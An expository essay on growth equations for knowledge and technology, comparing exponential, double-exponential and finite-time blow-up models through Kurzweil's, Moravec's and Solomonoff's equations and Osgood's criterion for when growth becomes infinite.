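# How knowledge grows when it feeds its own production: exponential, double-exponential and finite-time models

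## Growth rates, feedback and the claim of accelerating returns

Accelerating returns is the idea that technology improves faster and faster because people use existing technology to make better technology. Chip designers run their software on the last generation of chips, and researchers start from what earlier researchers published. Economists, physicists and computer scientists have turned the idea into equations in which the growth of knowledge depends on how much knowledge already exists. Small changes in those equations determine whether growth slows down, continues at a steady percentage, continues at an ever-rising percentage, or takes knowledge to infinity at a calculable date.

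The best-known version comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early text-recognition software and later worked on AI at Google. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described biological evolution and then technology as processes in which each stage produces the methods used to create the next. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gave the example of computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they worked at computer workstations, and the computers determined many details of the next design. Kurzweil traced the pattern back to fire and stone tools, which took tens of thousands of years to evolve and spread. The printing press took about a century, and mobile phones and the web took a few years.

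Kurzweil's law contains two claims. The first is that the rate of progress rises exponentially. The second is that people put more money and effort into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so that "the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially". These claims sound similar but describe different curves.

### Absolute increase, growth rate and doubling time

Let x be the size of whatever is growing. Here that is usually the knowledge stock, written A, meaning the accumulated useful knowledge or the level of technology. The absolute increase, dx/dt, is the amount x gains per unit of time. The simplest equation with feedback in it is

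dx/dt = f(x),

where f is some rule that turns the present size of x into its present speed of growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses this form to study AI systems that help to build their successors, and points out that physicists, engineers and economists all model feedback with equations of this type.

The growth rate is the proportional increase, (dx/dt)/x. In an example from Kurzweil, the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, and hardly anyone noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time. The absolute increase was a thousand times larger, but the growth rate was the same, because the network quadrupled in two years both times.

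When the growth rate is constant, the doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the growth rate. At 2% a year, x doubles about every 35 years. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, convert the 2010 world population growth rate of about 1.0% a year into a doubling time of 69 years. If the growth rate changes, so does the doubling time, and a sequence of doubling times is often the easiest way to identify the kind of growth.

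Some of Kurzweil's largest figures require only ordinary exponential growth. In the 2001 essay, he estimates that the pace of progress doubles roughly every decade and predicts about 20,000 years of progress, at the 2001 pace, during the twenty-first century. The arithmetic works if each decade counts at the pace it reaches by its end: 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the next, 80 in the one after, and so on up to 10,240, for a total of 20,460. Exponential growth is enough to produce this pattern, because when a quantity doubles every ten years at a constant growth rate, its absolute increase per decade also doubles every ten years.

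The stronger claim is that the growth rate itself rises, and Kurzweil supported it with doubling times. According to the essay, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. But in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the chart Kurzweil presents as the central trend shows computing per dollar from 1939 to 2023 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. A straight line on such a scale means a constant growth rate.

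### Four growth laws

Much of the literature uses one family of equations, dx/dt = k x^p, where k is a positive constant and the exponent p measures the strength of the feedback. These equations fall into three groups.

With p below 1, growth is slower than exponential. When x doubles, its absolute increase less than doubles, so the growth rate falls as x rises. With p equal to 1, growth is exponential, with a constant growth rate k and a constant doubling time. With p above 1, growth is hyperbolic. When x doubles, its absolute increase more than doubles. The growth rate rises with x, and x becomes infinite at a finite date. Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up, or a singularity.

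The family does not include double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, because no single power of x produces it. The equation dx/dt = k x(1 + ln x) does. Its growth rate is k(1 + ln x). Since the growth rate of x is also the rate at which ln x rises, 1 + ln x grows in proportion to itself, and so exponentially. Then x is the exponential of an exponential, which soon becomes enormous but remains finite at every date. Kurzweil's appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) arrives at an equation of this form.

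The table starts all four laws at x = 1 with a growth rate of 2% a year.

| Growth law | Equation | x after 10 years | x after 50 years | x after 100 years | Length of the first three doublings (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential | dx/dt = 0.02 x^(1/2) | 1.21 | 2.25 | 4 | 41, 59, 83 |
| Exponential | dx/dt = 0.02 x | 1.22 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 35, 35, 35 |
| Double-exponential | dx/dt = 0.02 x(1 + ln x) | 1.25 | 5.6 | about 595 | 26, 17, 13 |
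| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = 0.02 x^2 | 1.25 | infinite | no value | 25, 12.5, 6.25 |

The last column shows why the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50, so infinitely many doublings fit into fifty years. The double-exponential curve's doublings also get shorter, but not fast enough for their total time to be finite.

After ten years the four laws still lie within about 3% of each other. The hyperbolic curve takes 25 of its fifty years to double for the first time, and x has only reached 50 a year before the end. It is therefore hard to tell from a short or noisy record which law applies, and the gap between their forecasts grows without limit.

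Superexponential growth commonly means any growth whose rate keeps rising, whether double-exponential or hyperbolic. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's survey of economic models, distinguishes a "Type I growth explosion", in which the growth rate rises without bound, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Growth can also follow laws other than the four in the table. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the growth rate rises linearly, so the growth is superexponential but slower than double-exponential, and the measure never becomes infinite in finite time.

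Hardly anyone who uses hyperbolic equations expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings that writers have given to "singularity" and notes that few, if any, find infinite progress in finite time plausible. Kurzweil doesn't find it plausible either, and calls the capital-S Singularity a metaphor. Writers usually expect growth to level off in some way. The standard example is logistic growth, dx/dt = r x(K − x), where r is a positive constant. In this model, x grows almost exponentially at first and levels off as it approaches a ceiling K.

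Some economists have gone further and rejected the equation because of the infinity. Sandberg describes an argument that only the exponential (p = 1) is believable within the family dx/dt = k x^p, because with p above 1 knowledge becomes infinite at a future date, and with p below 1 it was zero at a finite date in the past. (The first row of the table, run backwards, reaches zero a hundred years before the start.) Sandberg replies that nobody should require such an abstract model to hold for all time, which seems right. A hyperbola that fits well over several doublings and then fails has still described those doublings, and something outside the equation has to take over before the blow-up date.

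### Why feedback need not mean acceleration

Knowledge can help to produce more knowledge even as its growth rate falls, as the first row of the table shows. Over the century, the absolute increase doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 a year because x is larger. But x quadruples over the same period, so the growth rate drops from 2% to 1%.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses a worked example to show when feedback makes growth accelerate. In the example, 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output goes back in as new input. Inputs then grow by 2 units, or 1%. Once inputs have doubled to 400, their growth rate depends on how much output has risen. If output has also doubled, to 40, inputs grow by 4 units, which is still 1%. If output has quadrupled to 80, inputs grow by 8 units, or 2%, and another doubling of inputs on the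 same terms raises the rate to 4%. If output has risen only to 30, inputs grow by 3 units and the rate falls to 0.75%, even though output is higher than before and a tenth of it still goes back in.

The test is therefore whether each doubling takes less time than the last, even though it adds twice as much. For a long time, the doubling time of world population did shrink. By Forethought's rough figures, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the Common Era, but only 60 years to double from 1.6 billion in 1900.

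Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition in percentages. If a 1% rise in the stock of technology raises the absolute increase by less than 1%, growth fizzles out. Growth is exponential only if the figure is exactly 1%, and it accelerates if the figure is higher. They apply this to the statistician I. J. Good's famous 1965 argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it may not, because each improvement can be harder to find than the last. They add that most technologies arguably contain feedback loops, so finding one in AI research settles very little by itself.

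Their condition applies only when every input from outside the loop stays fixed. Otherwise, an observer could mistake growth driven by more researchers or money for growth that sustains itself.

### The two questions that decide each case

Existing knowledge can greatly help further discovery by supplying better instruments, methods and starting points. It can also hinder discovery if researchers find the easy things first and leave the hard ones for their successors. Economists represent the balance between these effects with a single exponent in the idea production function, an equation for the output of new knowledge.

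Research input, written L, is the people, machines or money used to produce new knowledge at a given time. It might grow for reasons unrelated to the stock of knowledge. Or it might grow because knowledge grows, since better technology can feed a larger population, generate money for more laboratories or, in the case of AI, do the research.

For example, suppose A and L both start at 1 and dA/dt = 0.02 L A^(1/2), so that existing knowledge only weakly helps produce new knowledge.

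- If L never changes, this is the first row of the table: A reaches 4 after a century and its growth rate has halved.
- If L grows by itself at 2% a year, A reaches about 17.6 after a century. Its growth rate starts at 2% and climbs towards 4%, where it levels off. For decades this looks like acceleration, but it lasts only as long as something outside keeps L growing.
- If L rises in step with A, so that L = A, the equation becomes dA/dt = 0.02 A^(3/2), and A is infinite at year 100.

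Knowledge has the same direct effect on discovery in all three cases. In the last case, the total feedback exponent, which is the power of A after counting every route by which A raises its own growth, rises from 1/2 to 3/2. The entire increase comes from the route through L.

Raising the exponent on A from 1/2 to 1 matters as much. If L still grows by itself at 2% a year, the solution is then exactly the double-exponential row of the table. Kurzweil's appendix derives one of its double exponentials from a similar assumption, that the resources for computing grow exponentially.

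Hüsler and Sornette make a related point with a model of technology and population. In one version, each grows exponentially if the other stays fixed, but when each raises the other's growth rate, both become infinite at the same finite date. They offer this as an illustration, not a faithful model of the economy, but it has a practical implication. Someone who measured either one while the other was held fixed would find steady exponential growth and no sign that the two together would become infinite in finite time.

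## Kurzweil's equations and where the second exponential comes from

Kurzweil put the law of accelerating returns into equations twice, first in the 2001 essay and then in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, is fuller and derives double-exponential growth in two ways. In one derivation, the resources people devote to computing grow exponentially. In the other, knowledge speeds up its own growth through a network effect. Both use W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, V for the power of computers (calculations per second per unit of cost) and t for time.

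### Knowledge and computers alone

Kurzweil starts with two assumptions: computer power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computer power.

V = c1 W

dW/dt = c2 V

Here c1 and c2 are positive constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1 c2 W. The solution is W = W0 e^(c1 c2 t), where W0 is the knowledge at the start. W and V therefore both grow exponentially at the constant rate c1 c2. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls this result a "regular Moore's Law", after Gordon Moore of Intel, who observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years.

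The essay writes the same model as an integral, with W equal to a constant times all the computer power accumulated since time zero. Taken literally, this version produces no growth. Nothing has accumulated at time zero, so W and V are both zero, and there is no computing power to produce knowledge. The W0 in the appendix fixes this.

Kurzweil calls V = c1 W a conservative assumption, because innovations usually multiply each other's effects. A better circuit technology, a processor that starts one instruction before finishing the last, and a faster algorithm each multiply speed by some factor. Ten innovations that each double the speed raise it 1,024-fold, so V can't be proportional to the number of innovations. The equation holds only if W measures knowledge by its effect, so that anything that doubles V also counts as doubling W. V and W are then the same quantity in different units, and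 the model's growth depends entirely on the second equation, dW/dt = c2 V. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec makes V the exponential of W instead and gets infinite knowledge at a finite date, so the assumed relation between V and W affects the kind of growth as well as its speed.

The equation dW/dt = c2 V also has no term for people. Kurzweil applies the model to machines going back to the tabulators of the 1890 US census, which did not design their successors. For most of the twentieth century, the equation can hold only if engineers' output rose as fast as their machines improved. Kurzweil gives examples of computers helping engineers, but doesn't measure how much they helped.

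### Adding resources that grow by themselves

To get the second exponential, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people deploy for computation. The essay defines N as expenditure. Since V is power per unit of cost, N times V is the total amount of computing, and the new model makes the growth of knowledge proportional to that total:

N = c3 e^(c4 t)

dW/dt = c2 N V = c1 c2 c3 e^(c4 t) W

Dividing by W shows what has happened. The growth rate of knowledge is now c1 c2 N, so it is proportional to resources at every moment. If resources double, the growth rate doubles. Kurzweil has assumed that N grows exponentially, so the growth rate does too, and W is a double exponential:

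W = W(0) exp[(g/c4)(e^(c4 t) − 1)]

where W(0) is knowledge at time zero and g = c1 c2 c3 is its growth rate at that time. The appendix has a more compact version, W = W0 exp[(c1 c2 c3/c4) e^(c4 t)]. It is correct, but W0 no longer stands for knowledge at the start, as it did in the simpler model.

Suppose that knowledge initially grows at 10% a year and resources grow at 5% a year, both compounded continuously.

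| Year | Resources N | Growth rate of W | W if N grows 5% a year | W if N stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 16.5% | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 27.2% | 31 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 4.48 | 44.8% | 1,057 | 20 |
| 40 | 7.39 | 73.9% | about 354,000 | 55 |

Resources rise only 7.4-fold in forty years, but the doubling time of knowledge falls from seven years to about eleven months. If resources stop growing in year 20, the growth rate stays at 27.2% and W grows as a plain exponential, reaching about 7,100 times its starting value by year 40. If resources instead shrink by 5% a year from the beginning, W never exceeds 7.4 times its starting value. The relation between knowledge and computers is the same in all these cases, so the second exponential comes from Kurzweil's assumption that resources, N, grow exponentially.

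Even then, growth is double-exponential only because the power of W in the equation is exactly 1. With a lower power, exponentially growing resources eventually give W a constant growth rate, as in the earlier example with A^(1/2).

The 2001 essay makes an algebraic mistake when it gives the solution as a constant times (C3^(C6 t))^(C7 t), which Kurzweil calls a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals a constant times C3^(C6 C7 t²), the exponential of t squared. Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas a double exponential's rises by the same percentage. In the example above, the growth rate initially gains half a percentage point a year. If that gain stayed constant, W would rise about 3,000-fold in forty years instead of 354,000-fold. The mistake seems to affect only the printed solution, because the curve that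 Kurzweil fits to computing data in the same essay is a true double exponential. The appendix gives the solution in the correct form.

### What happens if resources respond to knowledge

Kurzweil's verbal explanation differs from the equation for N. In the 2001 essay, the second level of exponential growth comes from "another positive feedback loop" in which people devote more resources to computation because it has become more cost-effective. In a selection of essays for the anniversary of the 2005 book, Kurzweil (2020) repeats this explanation and adds that the number of chips factories produce grows exponentially alongside the power of each chip. In the appendix, Kurzweil even attributes the exponential growth of the whole economy to technology.

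The equation N = c3 e^(c4 t) contains neither W nor V, so it implies that spending on computers would grow just as fast if computers never improved.

We can put the loop into the equation by supposing that resources rise with the square root of knowledge. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, knowledge still starts out growing at 10% a year and resources at 5%. After ten years W has risen 4-fold, compared with 3.7-fold in the table. But faster growth in knowledge now makes resources grow faster too, and W becomes infinite in year 20, when its value in the table is 31.

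Growth is still hyperbolic if the square root is replaced by any other positive power of W, however small, because N times W is then proportional to W raised to a power above 1. Sandberg similarly finds that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth across the models in the survey. So the simplest mathematical version of Kurzweil's verbal argument leads to a singularity in the strict sense, which Kurzweil rejects.

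For a feedback loop to produce a double exponential, resources must respond much more weakly, rising with the logarithm of knowledge, so that every doubling of W adds the same amount to N. To reproduce the table, each doubling must add about 35% of the *original* level of resources, whether W is going from 1 to 2 or from 100,000 to 200,000. Kurzweil gives no reason to expect investors to behave this way, though they conceivably could.

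### The network argument

The other derivation does contain a logarithm. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* considers several equations in which knowledge speeds up its own growth, including dW/dt = C^W with C above 1, and dW/dt = W^a with a above 1. All of them reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil passes over them in favour of

dW/dt = W + W ln W.

The growth rate is 1 + ln W. The W term alone would give plain exponential growth, and Kurzweil interprets the W ln W term as a network effect.

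The interpretation comes from a dispute over what networks are worth. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, proposed that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n². Each user's share is then proportional to n, so doubling the size of the internet would make it twice as valuable to each existing user. Kurzweil thinks this overstates the value, and proposes that the value to each user is proportional to log n, for a total of n log n. Under his formula, growth from one million users to two million makes the network only about 5% more valuable to each user.

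That correction is sensible, because most people would get much less from their millionth contact than from their tenth. Kurzweil doesn't derive the logarithm, but one way to get it is to rank a person's contacts by usefulness. If the second is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, their total value is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows like ln n for large n.

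If Metcalfe's square replaces the logarithmic term, the equation becomes dW/dt = W + W². Starting from W = 1, W reaches infinity after about 0.69 units of time. In Kurzweil's equation, W has only reached 2.7 by then and stays finite forever. Whether the model has a singularity therefore depends on a rough judgement about how much people gain from a bigger internet.

It's also unclear why the value of a network to its users should determine the rate of discovery. A telephone network becomes more valuable when more people can call their relatives, but those calls don't advance chip design. A valuable network might attract investment, which could pay for research, but that effect belongs in N. The most promising explanation seems to be that the network might help researchers find and use each other's results. But n would then be the number of connected researchers, and Kurzweil would need another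 equation to link that number to the stock of knowledge, whereas the appendix just replaces n with W.

The argument for the logarithm was about people and their contacts, so it doesn't show how many other ideas a typical idea can usefully connect with. This gap remains even if someone defends the substitution by treating pieces of knowledge as the members of the network, each more useful because the others exist. That defense isn't absurd, since a new material can improve many old designs.

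The growth rate 1 + ln W also depends on the unit used to measure knowledge. A network has a natural unit, one user, and a lone user gets no value from it because log 1 = 0. Knowledge has no natural unit. Under this formula, it grows if W is above 1/e (about 0.37), stays constant at 1/e and shrinks below it, so changing the unit could turn growth into decline without any change in the world. To fix this, we can write the growth rate as a + b ln(W/W(0)), where a is the initial growth rate and b measures the strength of the feedback. Both numbers have to come from data, because the network argument doesn't determine them.

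### Checking the solution

The appendix gives W = exp(e^t) as the solution to dW/dt = W + W ln W, but this function solves dW/dt = W ln W. Its derivative is e^t exp(e^t), which equals W ln W because e^t = ln W.

In the equation as stated, 1 + ln W is the quantity that grows in proportion to itself, so 1 + ln W = C e^t and

W = exp(C e^t − 1), with C = 1 + ln W(0).

If W starts at 1, then C = 1, and the printed solution is too large by a factor of e (about 2.7) at every date. The error is harmless because both curves are double exponentials, and measuring W in a unit e times smaller turns the correct solution into the printed one.

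The two derivations can produce exactly the same curve. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, the network equation reproduces every number in the table's column for growing resources. But the two models respond differently to a shock. Suppose a lucky discovery doubles W at the start. In the resources model, the growth rate depends only on N, so after forty years W is still twice what it would have been without the discovery, at about 709,000. In the network model, the extra knowledge raises the growth rate immediately, and W reaches about 59 million. Without such a shock, a smooth historical record could fit both models perfectly, and we couldn't tell from it which mechanism was at work.

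### Why Kurzweil stops short of infinity

Kurzweil prefers a double exponential to a singularity because, he says, infinite knowledge is hard to imagine if matter and energy are finite, and the trends up to 2005 match a double exponential.

Finite matter and energy rule out infinite knowledge, but they also rule out a double exponential that continues indefinitely, which would reach those limits almost as quickly. In the 10% and 5% example, W grows by a factor of 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in about 91 years. Kurzweil accepts that physical limits matter and expects them to become an issue within a couple of centuries, though not during the twenty-first century. If a double exponential can be a good description until it meets those limits, a hyperbola can too, so physical limits give no reason to prefer either model.

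The remaining evidence in the appendix is the same shrinking doubling times of computer power that Kurzweil used in the 2001 essay. Whether they establish a double exponential is a separate question, but they also seem to have shaped the network derivation. Kurzweil first observes that the trends match a double exponential, then writes that the additional term "appears to be" of the form W log W, and then brings in networks to explain it. If he chose the equation to fit the data, the derivation is not independent support for a double exponential.

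### The claim after 2005

In 2001, Kurzweil reported plotting 49 calculating machines on a logarithmic scale and finding another exponential curve instead of a straight line. He presented this as a surprising discovery.

Kurzweil's later account is different. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he described computing per dollar since 1939 as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" and said it had improved by the same exponential step every year for 81 years. He presented the same chart as exponential growth in a podcast interview, TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025).

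*The Singularity Is Nearer* also opens with a simpler law. Kurzweil writes that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. This is the appendix's opening loop between knowledge and computers, without the growing resources. He puts the doubling time of computing per dollar at about sixteen months, and calculates that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as when the 2005 book appeared. The two figures agree, since 11,200-fold is about 13.5 doublings, or one every sixteen months over eighteen years. But sixteen months is longer than the one year he gave in 2005, when the doubling time was supposed to be shrinking. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a critical essay marking twenty years since the earlier book, notes that the sequel still emphasises exponential price-performance but no longer makes quantified projections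 from it.

For computing, then, Kurzweil has in effect returned to a single exponential. This is a problem for the resources model itself as well as for his forecast. If spending on computing kept growing exponentially, as Kurzweil assumed, dW/dt = c2 N V implies that the doubling time keeps falling. A steady doubling time would mean that growing resources were only enough to keep the growth rate constant, which happens when the power of W is below 1.

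## The boundary between double-exponential growth and infinity in finite time

Kurzweil assumes that computer power is proportional to knowledge, and the feedback loop between them produces ordinary exponential growth. Hans Moravec began with almost the same feedback loop but got growth that reaches infinity in finite time. He and Kurzweil discussed the difference with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In his 1993 essay on the "singularity", Vinge argued that machines more intelligent than people would create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter timescales. As Sandberg notes, the essay contains no quantitative model, so Moravec tried to supply one.

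### One assumption about computers and knowledge

Moravec's first attempt, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, dates from February 1999. It assumes that

V = exp(W),

so each addition to knowledge W multiplies computer power V by a fixed factor. Moravec was thinking of independent innovations, such as a better sorting algorithm and a simpler processor design, which multiply each other's effects.

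If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, then W = t and V = e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law. Moravec next supposed that computers do all the research, at a pace proportional to their speed:

dW/dt = V = exp(W).

The solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and increases to zero. V doubles between t = −8 and t = −4, again by t = −2 and again by t = −1, and becomes infinite at t = 0.

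In the version Moravec considered most realistic, people keep working while computers gradually overtake them, so dW/dt = 1 + V. At first V follows Moore's law. It becomes infinite exactly one original doubling time after computers start contributing as much as people (V = 1). If computer power originally doubled every two years, it becomes infinite two years after that point.

Kurzweil replied that exponential gains in computing often produce only linear gains in knowledge. The usual example is computer chess. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows that chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing skill, rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky partly explains this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) by noting that the computing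 a program needs grows exponentially with the number of moves it searches ahead.

This objection doesn't count against V = exp(W), which already implies that knowledge rises linearly when computing rises exponentially. It is stronger against Moravec's other equation, dW/dt = V, in which a computer a thousand times as fast makes discoveries a thousand times as fast. If the pace of discovery rises only with the logarithm of computer power, then dW/dt = ln V = W, so knowledge grows exponentially and computer power grows double-exponentially, as V = exp(e^t). Kurzweil could therefore have accepted Moravec's assumption about innovations, V = exp(W), and still avoided the singularity.

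The chess evidence also depends on the scale. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64%, so every 100 points multiply the odds of winning by about 1.8. The same straight line is exponential progress when measured in odds. Chip-making is a counterexample even without a change of scale. Intel's research spending has grown exponentially, but Yudkowsky points out that the computing power of its chips has also grown exponentially, with a shorter doubling time. He concludes that no single law covers all such cases.

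Moravec soon conceded that V = exp(W) was too optimistic. New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a larger store of knowledge may take more computing. But his model still produced a singularity when he weakened the assumption to V = exp(√W), and even to V = W². Total computing power would rise with the square of knowledge if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rose in proportion to knowledge. Only V = W, Kurzweil's assumption, gave exponential growth. Moravec couldn't solve the cases between W and W², and guessed that growth just short of a singularity would be too fast to compute.

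### The equations of 2003

That guess was wrong, as Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, discovered. The new equations use a single quantity x, which starts at 1, and write a power slightly above 1 as (n+1)/n:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with the solution x = (n/(n − t))^n.

This solution becomes infinite at t = n. If n is 1, the power is 2 and the singularity comes at t = 1. If n is 1,000, the power is 1.001 and the singularity comes at t = 1,000. As n increases, the solution approaches e^t and the singularity comes later, but it still occurs for any power above 1.

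Moravec then tried equations that lie between x and every higher power of x.

| dx/dt | Solution | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| x(1 + ln x) | exp(e^t − 1) | never |
| x(1 + (ln x)²) | exp(tan t) | t = π/2 (about 1.57) |
| x(1 + ln x)² | exp(t/(1 − t)) | t = 1 |
| x(1 + ln x)(1 + ln(1 + ln x)) | exp(exp(e^t − 1) − 1) | never |

The first row is the equation that Kurzweil defends with the network argument. Squaring its logarithm makes x infinite at a finite date. Multiplying by a logarithm of the logarithm instead produces triple-exponential growth, which stays finite at every date, but raising that new factor to any power above 1 makes x infinite at a finite date again. Moravec noticed the pattern and ended by wondering what would happen if the layers of logarithms went on forever.

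### Osgood's criterion

The American mathematician William Osgood had published a test in 1898 that explains the pattern. Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa (2010), in *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations*, state it for any equation dx/dt = f(x) in which f is positive. When x is growing at speed f(x), it takes a time dx/f(x) to rise by a small amount dx. The time it takes to rise from its starting value x0 to infinity is therefore

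T = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x0 to infinity.

If the integral is finite, x becomes infinite at exactly T; otherwise x is finite at every date. *Blow up in finite time* (2024) points out that this test doesn't require solving the growth equation, and that a rough bound on the integral also bounds T.

For Moravec's power (n+1)/n, the integral is n. For f(x) = x, the time needed to reach x is ln x, which has no upper limit. For f(x) = x(1 + ln x), it is ln(1 + ln x), which also has no upper limit but rises extremely slowly. For f(x) = x(1 + ln x)², it is 1 − 1/(1 + ln x), which never exceeds 1.

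The nested logarithms follow from a substitution. Let u = 1 + ln x, so that du = dx/x. Then

∫ dx/(x(1 + ln x)^q) = ∫ du/u^q.

The right-hand side is the integral for plain power-law growth with power q. The substitution therefore reduces the problem to the original one, with u in place of x, and the dividing line is again q = 1. The same substitution works for each further layer of logarithms, and each layer adds a level of exponentiation to the solution.

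Moravec's endless product of layers has no useful limit, because for any x above 1 the successive factors approach 1 so slowly that their product is infinite. With enough layers, x can pass any chosen number by any chosen date without ever becoming infinite. There is no fastest law without a singularity, because no series marks the boundary between finite and infinite sums. For every series with an infinite sum there is another that grows more slowly, and for every series with a finite sum there is another that converges more slowly. Mathematicians have known since 1873 that there is no such boundary series, and *Convergence and divergence testing theory and applications by Integration at a point* (2015) credits Paul du Bois-Reymond with showing it.

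When x grows at the rate x(1 + ln x), its kth doubling takes roughly 1/k units of time once k is large. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so x stays finite at any finite time.

Ceballos-Lira and colleagues also extend the test to growth that depends on an outside input, dx/dt = a(t) f(x). Growth blows up only if the total input, a(t) added up over all time, exceeds Osgood's integral. In Kurzweil's resources model f(W) = W, so the integral is infinite, and even exponentially growing resources can't make W infinite in finite time. If f(x) = x^1.1 and x starts at 1, the integral is 10. An input that starts at 1 and decays continuously at a rate of 20% per unit of time adds up to only 5, so x levels off at 1,024.

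Someone who doesn't know the form of the growth equation, and gives x ln x some chance of being right, has no reason to dismiss the zone between exponential growth and a singularity. The zone can look too thin to matter, since even exponential growth is what economists call a "knife-edge" case, requiring a power of exactly 1. Ord replies that this argument depends mostly on the choice of a power law.

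### How the laws compare before the singularity

With n = 10 the power is 1.1 and the singularity comes at t = 10. All three curves in the table start at x = 1 with the same growth rate.

| t | Exponential, e^t | Hyperbola, (10/(10 − t))^10 | Double exponential, exp(e^t − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 595 |
| 5 | 148 | 1,024 | about 10^64 |
| 9 | 8,103 | 10^10 | more than 10^3,518 |

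At t = 1 the hyperbola is only 5% above the exponential. Each of its doublings takes about 7% less time than the last, so an observer who had seen two or three doublings would need very accurate data to notice the trend.

Even perfect data could not settle whether growth reaches infinity in finite time, because Osgood's integral extends to infinite x and every record stops at a finite value. If x follows the hyperbola until it reaches 10^10 and then grows exponentially, the record up to that point is the same, but there is no singularity. A divergent sum can also grow so slowly that it appears to converge. Niculescu and Prăjitură (2012), in *Some open problems concerning the convergence of positive series*, repeat G. H. Hardy's example of the sum of 1/(n ln n ln ln n), which is infinite but passes 10 only after 10^(10^100) terms.

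*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes estimating the feedback exponent from data, as the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. If the exponent stays above 1 by some fixed margin, growth reaches infinity in finite time. A single estimate above 1 is weak evidence of this, because a double exponential's exponent is also above 1. For the double exponential in the table, the exponent is 1 + 1/(1 + ln x), which starts at 2 and falls towards 1. When x is about 8,100, it equals 1.1, the same as the hyperbola's.

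The last column of the table also shows that a law without a singularity can grow far faster than one with a singularity. The double exponential's growth rate, 1 + ln x, is higher than the hyperbola's, x^(1/10), until x reaches about 5 × 10^15. By the time the hyperbola catches up in size, both curves have passed 10^9,565 and less than 10^−955 units of time remain before the singularity. This order depends on the exponent, and with a power of 2 the hyperbola leads from the beginning. Over any range that a real quantity could cover, the strength of the feedback matters more than whether the equation has a singularity.

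### The argument from shrinking doubling times

The idea that computers will speed up their own improvement is older than Moravec's equations. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) started from the estimate that the cost of computing halved every four years. Solomonoff argued that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the work would go twice as fast and the halving time would fall to two years.

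In the model's two equations, c is the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is annual spending on AI, scaled so that R = 1 would buy machines equal to the whole human community in a year at the initial price.

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c, with A = (ln 2)/4

Together they give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because of the c² term, the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R, even though spending never rises. Solomonoff calculated this "infinity point" as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Osgood's integral gives slightly earlier times of 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years.

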